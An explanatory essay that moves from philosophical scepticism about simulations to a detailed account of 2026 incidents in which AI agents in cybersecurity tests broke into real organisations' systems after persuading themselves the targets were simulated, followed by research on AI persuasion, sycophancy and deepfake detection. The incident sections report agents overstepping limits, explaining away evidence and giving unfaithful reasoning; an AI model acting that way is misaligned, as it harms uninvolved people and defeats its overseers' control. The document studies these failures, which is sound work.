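The first premise seems true because a perfect simulation would produce the same experiences as a real world. Any observation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, so looking at one's hands doesn't change the odds of being in a simulation. The second premise relies on closure, the principle that someone who knows one thing and correctly deduces another from it also knows the second. If I have hands, I am not a handless brain receiving signals from a computer. So if I knew that I had hands, I could deduce, and therefore know, that I was not such a brain. But under the first premise, I cannot know this.

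Robert Nozick rejected the second premise in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He held that a belief is knowledge only if it tracks the fact, meaning that the person would believe it if it were true and would not if it were false. This condition is similar to grounding, but applies to beliefs. Someone who had lost their hands in an accident would notice, so the belief that they have hands tracks the fact. Someone in a perfect simulation would still believe they were outside one, so that belief does not track the fact. On this account, people know that they have hands but do not know that they are not handless brains.

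Many philosophers find that combination hard to accept, and Saul Kripke showed that Nozick's test gives odd results in ordinary cases too. Suppose a county is full of fake barns, but nobody can paint the fakes red. A driver sees a real red barn. If there had been no red barn there, the driver would not have believed there was one. But if there had been no barn at all, a fake of another colour might have stood there and fooled the driver. By Nozick's test, the driver knows that there is a red barn but not that there is a barn.

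Fred Dretske's *Epistemic Operators* (1970) argues that knowledge requires ruling out only the relevant alternatives. To know that an animal in the zebra enclosure is a zebra, a zoo visitor must be able to tell it from a lion, but need not be able to tell it from a painted mule unless there is some reason to suspect the zookeepers. On this view, a perfect simulation is normally also irrelevant. The theory's weakness is that it needs a rule for which possibilities are relevant. David Lewis proposed in *Elusive Knowledge* (1996) that a possibility is relevant whenever people are attending to it. People then lose their knowledge as soon as someone mentions the simulation and regain it when the conversation moves on, so the sceptic is right whenever scepticism is being discussed.

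Hilary Putnam attacked the first premise in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) by arguing that words refer to things partly through causal contact with them. A brain that has always been in a vat has never had the right kind of contact with vats, so its word "vat" refers at most to something in the program that produces its experiences. Its thought "I am a brain in a vat" is therefore false. Anyone who can think that thought can conclude that it isn't true of them.

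This argument doesn't help someone a scientist put in a vat last night, because they learned the word "vat" from real vats. Even a lifelong brain in a vat might be in the situation the sceptic fears but lack the words to describe it. Language models are more like the person put in a vat last night. They learned the word "server" from people who had worked with real servers, so if a model's words refer to anything, it can express the sceptic's worry in the ordinary sense of the words.

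David Chalmers accepts that we may be unable to rule out a perfect simulation, but denies that this threatens ordinary knowledge. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003) and *Reality+* (2022), he argues that a lifelong inhabitant of such a simulation would be right about most things. In his view, tables and hands would exist there, made of bits at the lowest level. Discovering this would change the inhabitant's understanding of what tables are made of, as quantum physics changed ours, without showing that tables don't exist.

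Chalmers's reply depends on the idea that anything with the right pattern of causes and effects counts as a hand. A critic who thinks that a hand must occupy physical space will say that the inhabitant has no hands. The reply works best for a simulation that is complete and permanent. Someone who entered a simulation yesterday still means physical tables by "table", and would be wrong about the tables there. The reply also doesn't establish that the other people in the simulation have minds.

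### A question with testable consequences

An agent taking a cybersecurity test needs to know whether a server is part of its exercise, which is a smaller question than whether its whole world is simulated. A test server and a company's server exist in the same world, but they differ in who owns them, what they connect to and who suffers if the agent damages them. These differences leave traces because the people who build practice networks have limited time and money. For example, an imitation news website might have a convincing front page but not twenty years of articles behind it.

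The strength of a clue depends on how much more likely it is to appear in a real environment than in a simulated one. A realistic login page is weak evidence of a real company, since test builders add realistic details on purpose. Thousands of unrelated websites that all work properly would be strong evidence of a real environment, because hardly anyone would build them for a test.

Suppose an agent's operators have told it that it has no internet access, so it reasonably starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that a server is real. It then finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the server is real as if it is simulated. The probability rises to only about 1%, so the agent can still reasonably think the server is simulated. After three such findings, the probability is about 50%. This assumes the findings are independent, which they might not be, because a builder who faked one may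 have faked the others too. But an agent that starts again from 1 in 1,000 with each finding will never notice that the evidence has accumulated.

The replies to scepticism do little to help an agent here. Dretske's zoo visitor, looking at zebras, can ignore the possibility that they are painted mules because zoos rarely have them. An agent can't ignore either possibility, because agents are often in simulations and sometimes in real systems. Chalmers's argument that a perfect simulation would be a reality of its own doesn't help either, because if the agent deletes a customer's record from a company's database, the customer loses the record whatever the world is ultimately made of.

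### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that three of the company's models entered the systems of real organisations. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent must break into a fictional target and find hidden information. Anthropic had told them that their environment was a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it had reached by the time it published had not noticed anything.

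Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry used by programmers around the world. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model later entered a real company's database. Early in the run it had written that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the security of its connections, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The date was poor evidence, because people always use a model after its training text ends, so a real environment will normally show a later date than the model expects. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

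An internal research model lost contact with its assigned target after the test system automatically shut it down. The model looked elsewhere, reached the internet and spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether what it had found was real. A security certificate matched the genuine one exactly, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet, assumed neighbouring systems were other contestants' targets and broke into one. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

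Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. It recognised that the company and its users were real, but assumed that they were part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site from the test network. The model continued its attack in all four runs in which this happened. Even a perfect test of whether the website was real would not have corrected this mistake, because the model was wrong about whether it had permission.

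The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes a further case from January, which Anthropic missed in its first review and disclosed on 9 September. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command to do so did not work, and it eventually broke into another organisation's system. In its reasoning, it mostly described the systems it attacked as part of the exercise, though it never called the environment simulated.

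The problem affects more than one developer's models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models, also in a test by Irregular, broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company.

### From a mistaken belief to biased reasoning

In July Anthropic explained the incidents mainly as an operational failure. The models had been told there was no internet access, so they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. The company was also somewhat encouraged that its internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting when it recognised a real target.

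By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. Biased reasoning means that a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness means that it is willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed. Reasoning traces can be unfaithful, so a trace that repeatedly mentions a simulation does not establish that the model acted because it believed it was in one.

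The researchers restarted the internal model from the point where it had recognised the real company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of attempts, so the encouraging result in the original run may have been luck.

### How Anthropic tested the explanations

The researchers checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. They showed each tool result from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the run. The fresh copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly read new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. It attributed 72% of the results to the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%. Anthropic concludes that the context of the run biased the model's reading.

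The gap between 79% and 1% overstates the bias somewhat. The researchers asked the fresh copies directly whether each result came from a real system, whereas nobody had asked the model during the run. The fresh copies also hadn't seen the instruction saying that there was no internet, which would have led a reasonable agent to call fewer results real. But the instruction can't justify holding on to the conclusion despite so much contrary evidence. The internal research model showed a smaller gap. Fresh copies judged 66% of its evidence to be real, compared with 31% in the original run. Those figures cover only the period when it was deliberating about the question, so they aren't directly comparable with those for Mythos 5.

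The researchers also paused Mythos 5's run at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this in up to about 88% of answers. The rate had dropped to about 15% by its 250th action and was near zero when it published the package, around the 1,400th. Over that period the model had gathered more evidence that the internet was real, so an unbiased reading should have made the rate rise. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read, and in 13% otherwise. However, these answers are self-reports, and Anthropic found that they changed with the wording of the question.

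Rerunning the model with edited evidence avoids relying on what it says about itself. The researchers changed something in the record of a run, restarted the model from that point and counted how often it still took the harmful course:

| Model | What the researchers added | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | It said that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
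| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | It never published the package by the original route, though in 22% it looked for a simulated one |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | It stopped in 100%, up from 5.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It acted against the company in 67%, compared with 69% before |
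| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | It acted in 23%, mostly by reading without changing anything |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | It never acted |

When Mythos 5 was made less sure that the target was simulated, it admitted the doubt and carried on, which suggests that it hadn't gone ahead because it was sure. A plain statement that the target was real did stop it, so the simulation story still had some bearing on its behaviour. Mythos 5 seems to have needed near certainty that a system was real before it would leave the system alone. For Opus 4.7, only evidence about permission made a difference, which fits what it had written during the run.

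Another experiment suggests how a model can stop paying attention to a doubt. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since then. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the internal model and Opus 4.7.

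Edited reruns have weaknesses. The additions may look artificial, and in longer reruns another Claude model made up the responses of the systems under attack. Each rerun also started from a history in which the model had already done questionable things, so some of the later misbehaviour may have simply continued the earlier text. Adding "this is real" to the internal model's reasoning shows what the model does once it has reached that conclusion, but not what evidence would lead it there.

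Finally, the researchers examined the models' activations. One tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. Traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in comparable text. A second tool uses a language model to describe activations in prose. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called the environment simulated, the description contained a sign that the environment was real.

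This is the weakest evidence. The first difference is small, and the second tool is a language model, so it can invent things. In some cases it described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so the tool may only have been summarising the text. Anthropic treats these results as suggestive but inconclusive, and reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

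A language model also sorted most of the answers and reasoning in all these experiments into categories. Anthropic therefore trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict in one condition will probably be too strict in the other.

### Where the bias might come from

Anthropic did not find a single cause, but one of its suggestions is that models learn to expect simulations because many of their training environments are simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that a website or program was not real. It was right about the website each time. A model that always answered "simulated" would be highly reliable during training but wrong in every case where a mistake harms someone, like the program that labels every scan "normal".

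The company also regrets leaving out of the final Mythos 5 early versions of exercises that make a task impossible and reward the model for accepting that it can't be done. It left them out partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. A version trained with more such exercises later scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

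All of this comes from the models' developer, Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks outside investigators should also be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it concerns the company's use of AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the investigation. Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can at least check the company's interpretation of it.

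### Tests in which the model is right to suspect a simulation

Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise with no permitted solution to test whether newer models would make the same mistake. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or deceiving someone, in 82% of runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The newer models did this only after stating that their environment was simulated.

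The models were right that the test environments were simulated, which makes the result hard to interpret. A model that behaves badly only in environments it correctly identifies as simulated might never harm anyone. But Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems, so a model's claim to be in a simulation is poor assurance that its actions are harmless. The tests also don't cover the latest model, Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released afterward. Zvi Mowshowitz reviews it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

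In another case, a model got part of its situation right. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests agents on simulated networks. In a test in late July, it deliberately allowed internet access, and Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an unrelated project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real". Yet the model seems to have concluded that the project's developers were part of the test. AISI's technical paper, which Simon Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

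Anthropic and AISI each published further analyses on 23 October. Anthropic reran the GitHub case with a warning in the model's notes about harm to real people. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), a warning before the attack reduced the share of reruns in which the model attacked from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model gave up in only 2% of reruns, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit proof that the developers were real. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that AISI also found that Mythos 5 continued after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. In the September experiments, a plain statement had stopped the model from publishing its package, perhaps because the statement came before the model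 had published anything.

Newer models behaved much better in both analyses. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or better because it thinks somebody is watching. Unless testers know which effect is larger, they cannot tell whether the measured rate of harmful behaviour is higher or lower than the rate in real use.

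### Deciding without knowing

An agent does not have to settle whether a target is real before it can choose sensibly. Suppose that an action gains 1 point if the target is simulated and costs 100 points if it is real, and that doing nothing scores 0. If p is the probability that the target is real, acting is worth on average

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 100 = 1 − 101p

which is positive only if p is below 1/101, or about 0.99%. An agent that is 98% sure it is in a simulation should leave the target alone.

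| Probability that the target is real | Average value of acting |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.90 |
| 1% | −0.01 |
| 2% | −1.02 |
| 5% | −4.05 |
| 25% | −24.25 |

When Anthropic's researchers paused Mythos 5 and asked how likely it was that its target was real, the model answered 5%. They pointed out that it had said it would not take this step against a real target, and asked why it was proceeding. It then called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to "1 to 2% or less". On the figures above, acting was clearly wrong at 5% and still wrong at 1%. The model had no new evidence about the target, only a reminder that its first answer did not fit what it was doing. It also argued that registering an account did no harm in itself, even though the account was for publishing the package.

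The same calculation applies to whether the model has permission to enter a system. When asked what the system was, Opus 4.7 gave an average probability of 25% that it belonged to a real company unrelated to the exercise. If entering such a system loses 100 points and entering a permitted one gains 1, the expected result of entering is a loss of about 24 points, even though the model thought it more likely than not that it had permission.

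The loss of 100 is only an illustration. If acting gains G when the target is simulated and loses C when it is real, acting is worthwhile only if p, the probability that the target is real, is below G/(G + C). For a gain of 1, the limit is 9% if the loss is 10 and 0.1% if the loss is 1,000. When the limit is this low, small errors in p can change the decision, and an agent that wants to finish its task has a reason to underestimate p. A fixed rule against certain actions would at least not depend on the agent's estimate. In July, Anthropic similarly held that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went were wrong regardless of what it believed.

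An agent can also look for more evidence before it acts. If it starts with a 5% probability that the target is real, it needs a finding more than 5.3 times as probable in a simulation as in reality to get below 1/101. The internal research model's mixed results would hardly be enough, and it interpreted them with a bias. Asking the operator is usually better. Suppose asking loses 0.1 points and always gets the right answer. At 5%, asking first and acting only if the target is simulated has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 points, compared with −4.05 for acting at once and 0 for giving up.

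Whoever sets up a test can remove much of the agent's doubt by listing the systems it may touch. The agent then only has to check whether a system is on the list, which is easier than working out whether the system is real. Without a list, an agent that stops at a 1% doubt would arguably be useless for security work, where it can rarely be certain of anything. None of the prompts in the four Anthropic incidents included such a list. An agent may still ignore the limits it is given. XenoSpectrum reports that some of AISI's exercises mistakenly put the route to the intended solution off limits, and that Mythos 5 tried to attack that route anyway in 7 of 10 runs.

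Agents also need a way to stop. Anthropic reran the internal research model with an added instruction that it could end the task, without penalty, if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. When restarted from the point where its original target disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. When restarted from the later point where it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of reruns.

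## Why false accounts convince people

When Claude Mythos 5 found signs that its target was real, it mostly explained them away to fit the story it was already following. People also accept accounts for reasons that have little to do with truth. A reader who can't check an account against the facts has to judge it by other features, such as how detailed it is, how familiar it sounds and how many reasons it offers. A language model can give a false account these features as easily as a true one.

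### Detail, repetition and ease of reading

Adding a detail to a story can never make the story more probable, because the original story is true in every case where the more detailed one is. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call this the conjunction rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*.

Adding detail to an account can't make it more likely to be true, but people often judge that it does. In a well-known psychology experiment, participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They then judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of the participants, 85% chose the feminist bank teller (cited in Charness, Karni and Levin, 2010), even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The description sounds more like a feminist than a bank teller, so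 the extra detail makes the statement resemble Linda more, and people seem to judge probability by that resemblance.

Some participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their answer was reasonable. Another experiment rules out that kind of reading. In 1982, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. A different group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave higher estimates. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have understood the shorter one as excluding an invasion.

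Tversky and Kahneman found this error much less often when they asked how many people out of 100 would fit each description. Charness and colleagues found it less often when they paid participants for correct answers, and less often still when participants could discuss the question.

Suppose a chatbot says that an artist finished a painting in 1889, that a doctor was its first owner and that it now hangs in Oslo. If each statement has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A reader who finds each statement plausible may be about 80% confident in the whole account, even though it has about a 49% chance of containing an error. With ten such statements, the chance that all are true falls to about 11%. It falls less if the statements depend on each other, for example because they all come from the same museum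 catalogue.

Detail in a human witness's account can be good evidence that it is true, because inventing many details that fit together takes effort. Language models can invent them without that effort, as their detailed descriptions of missing images showed. If a model's false accounts are as detailed as its true ones, the detail is almost no evidence of which are true.

Repetition makes statements more believable, even when people learn nothing new about them. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements on each of three occasions, two weeks apart. The same 20 statements appeared each time, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while the ratings of new statements stayed about the same.

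Making a statement easier to read can also make people more likely to believe it. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were either easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easily read statements true more often than chance, but not the others. The effects of repetition and readability are small, and researchers usually find them with statements about things participants know little about, which people often ask chatbots about.

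### What makes an AI system persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is the largest investigation of persuasion by AI to date. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with the model, which argued for a set position, and rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference, in percentage points, between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

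A 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted readers' opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it shifted opinions about 41% more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers then compared ways of making a model more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Personalising the arguments, which has caused much public concern, added only 0.4 points on average. Instructions and later training could matter more: instructions raised persuasiveness by as much as 27%, and later training by as much as 51%. Of eight strategies, telling the model to provide facts and evidence was the most effective. It had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction.

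To check accuracy, the researchers had a language model with web search rate 466,769 claims that the models had made. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but most of the methods that raised persuasion lowered that share:

| Change | Persuasive effect, in points | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | +3.5 | down 12.5 points |
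| A second model picks the reply likely to persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | down 2.2 points |
| An instruction to provide facts and evidence | +2.3 | down from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, which could be chance | up 4.9 points |
| An instruction to use invented facts (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.7, which could be chance | down 2.5 points |

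The successful methods all led models to make more claims that someone could check. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When the researchers combined the most persuasive model, instruction and training, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. Under these conditions, the models made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition. The average listener therefore heard nearly seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, but also nearly 16 accurate ones instead of about five.

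Persuasiveness and inaccuracy rose together in the study, but this does not show that the false claims were what persuaded people. The researchers found some evidence that they weren't. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, and conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the total number of claims was taken into account. The test with invented facts is weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A model pushed to produce many facts may run out of well-established ones and add doubtful ones. False claims can still mislead listeners even if they are only as persuasive as true ones.

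### AI against expert human persuaders

A later preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (first posted in June 2026), compares AI systems with human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. The AI systems had a persuasive effect of about 14 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people recruited online, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours, and could earn bonuses.

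Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement could be due to chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It lost its lead only when the researchers held it to the debaters' length and speed. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

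Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. These are correlations, but they are hard to reconcile with listeners noticing and discounting falsehoods.

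In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects did not last. When the researchers asked participants for their opinions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Participants were paid to talk with a stranger, typically for 14 minutes, which people rarely do with a political campaign. The researchers did not test persuasion face to face or by someone the listener already trusts.

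### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same ability can correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group discussed something else with the model. Belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. It occurred even among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

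Psychologists had often assumed that facts have little power over such beliefs, because believers hold them to satisfy emotional needs. The AI might have succeeded for other reasons, such as its patience or its appearance of neutrality. To find out, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Belief on a 100-point scale fell as follows in the first of their two experiments:

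| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Original version | 10.9 |
| The AI informs instead of trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know that the AI wants to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The exchange is presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI persuades without facts, evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that made a clear difference. Without them, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In the second experiment, a single message written for the participant had about 79% of the full conversation's effect, so the back-and-forth was not essential.

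The first experiment could detect only differences of about half the original effect or more, so the AI's manner may still matter somewhat. The instruction to avoid facts also removed sources, evidence and reasoning together, so the result does not show which of them mattered most. The researchers did not test a version with false facts, so it is also unclear whether the facts had to be true.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a model argue for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version, with its safeguards, had about the same effects. In these conditions,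 feeling convinced gave a participant almost no evidence about whether the theory was true.

Participants in the first two experiments thought the model arguing for the conspiracy gave stronger arguments and more new information. An analysis of all four experiments found slightly higher overall ratings for the model arguing against it, so it is unclear which side people generally rate more highly.

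Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, and 7% did when the model argued for it. Participants also wrote imaginary social media posts before and after talking to newer models. Arguments against a theory changed what they were willing to post far more than arguments for it, perhaps because people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

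The researchers also told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, from 11.9 points to 4.6, and left it roughly as effective at debunking them. Promotion became less effective partly because the model refused to promote the theory in 15% of conversations, and often ended up arguing against it.

But accurate claims could still mislead people. When the truth-constrained model did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. It could mention a suspicious fact and leave out the ordinary explanation, or combine two true statements in a way that suggested a false connection. A reader who checked every sentence would find few errors but could still end up with a false belief.

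When told to promote the theory and allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly disobeyed and argued against the theory, which lowered belief by 14 points. In the first experiment, participants later learned that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief then fell to about six points below its starting level. The correction came immediately and named the specific falsehoods, which seldom happens outside an experiment.

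### Long conversations with an agreeable chatbot

In those experiments, researchers told the model what to argue. A chatbot can also strengthen a false belief without such an instruction, by agreeing with the user. This tendency, called sycophancy, can develop in training if people reward answers that agree with them.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines real conversations in which users and chatbots built up delusional beliefs. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had great significance, and in 36.3% they summarised what the user had said. They often restated a user's idea, extended it and then told the user how important it was. They sometimes dismissed evidence that users brought up against the idea.

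The logs show what happened in conversations that went wrong, but not how common such conversations are or whether the users would have developed similar beliefs without a chatbot. People who are becoming delusional may talk to chatbots more and steer them towards agreement.

Controlled experiments give better evidence of cause, though they have tested milder beliefs. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had people discuss personal conflicts with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more, so developers who follow users' ratings would have a reason to keep the sycophancy.

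A sycophantic chatbot can mislead people without stating anything false. Suppose a user thinks a theory has a 50% chance of being true, and ten facts are relevant to it. Each fact has a 60% chance of favouring the theory if the theory is true and a 40% chance if it is false, so a favourable fact multiplies the odds by 1.5 and an unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. If the theory is false, we expect about four favourable facts and six unfavourable ones. A user who hears all ten should lower the probability to 31%. If the chatbot mentions only the four favourable ones, and the user takes them for a fair sample, the user's probability rises to 84%.

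*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) mathematically models a chatbot user who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule. In simulations, the chatbot's sycophancy made this user more likely to become confident in something false. Preventing the chatbot from stating falsehoods helped, as did warning the user about sycophancy. Even with both measures, false beliefs were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot once sycophancy reached 0.2 on a scale where 0 means always impartial.

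This shows that the problem can occur without careless thinking. The researchers simulated the users, so we can't tell from this how often real users are affected. Real people can also ask a friend, look for contrary evidence or stop talking to the chatbot.

### Telling synthetic media from real recordings

Viewers tend to take a picture or recording as showing an event, whereas an argument only gives them reasons to believe it happened. Whether a synthetic recording misleads them depends first on whether they can tell that it is synthetic. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 56 papers. On average, people were right 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

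| Medium | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Voices | 62% | 38–83% |
| Video | 57% | 48–67% |
| Images | 53% | 42–65% |
| Text | 52% | 37–66% |

Every interval includes 50%, so the analysis doesn't show that people do better than guessing with any of these media. The intervals are also wide, and a crude face swap is much easier to spot than a careful one.

More recent tests give similar figures. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Roca and colleagues at Microsoft analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz. Players were right 62% of the time, and did best with portraits of people and worst with landscapes.

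In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan and colleagues (2025) found that listeners judged 58% of AI copies of real speakers' voices to be human. They judged 62% of real voices to be human and took the other 38% for synthetic ones. Hearing a voice as human is therefore very weak evidence that it is. If real and copied voices are equally common, that judgement raises the probability that the voice is real from 50% to about 52%.

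Participants in these tests know that some of the items are fake and look for signs of it, whereas someone scrolling through a news feed usually doesn't. But the tests also remove context that people could otherwise use, such as who posted a video and whether anyone else reported the event. The generators tested are older than those available in late 2026, so people may now do worse.

### Recordings as a check on testimony

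The philosopher Regina Rini argues that synthetic recordings could do harm even if they fooled nobody. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), she describes how recordings support testimony, the practice of telling each other that something is true. Sometimes people can use a recording to correct a speaker directly. For example, if a mayor denies promising to keep a library open, a video of the meeting can settle the matter.

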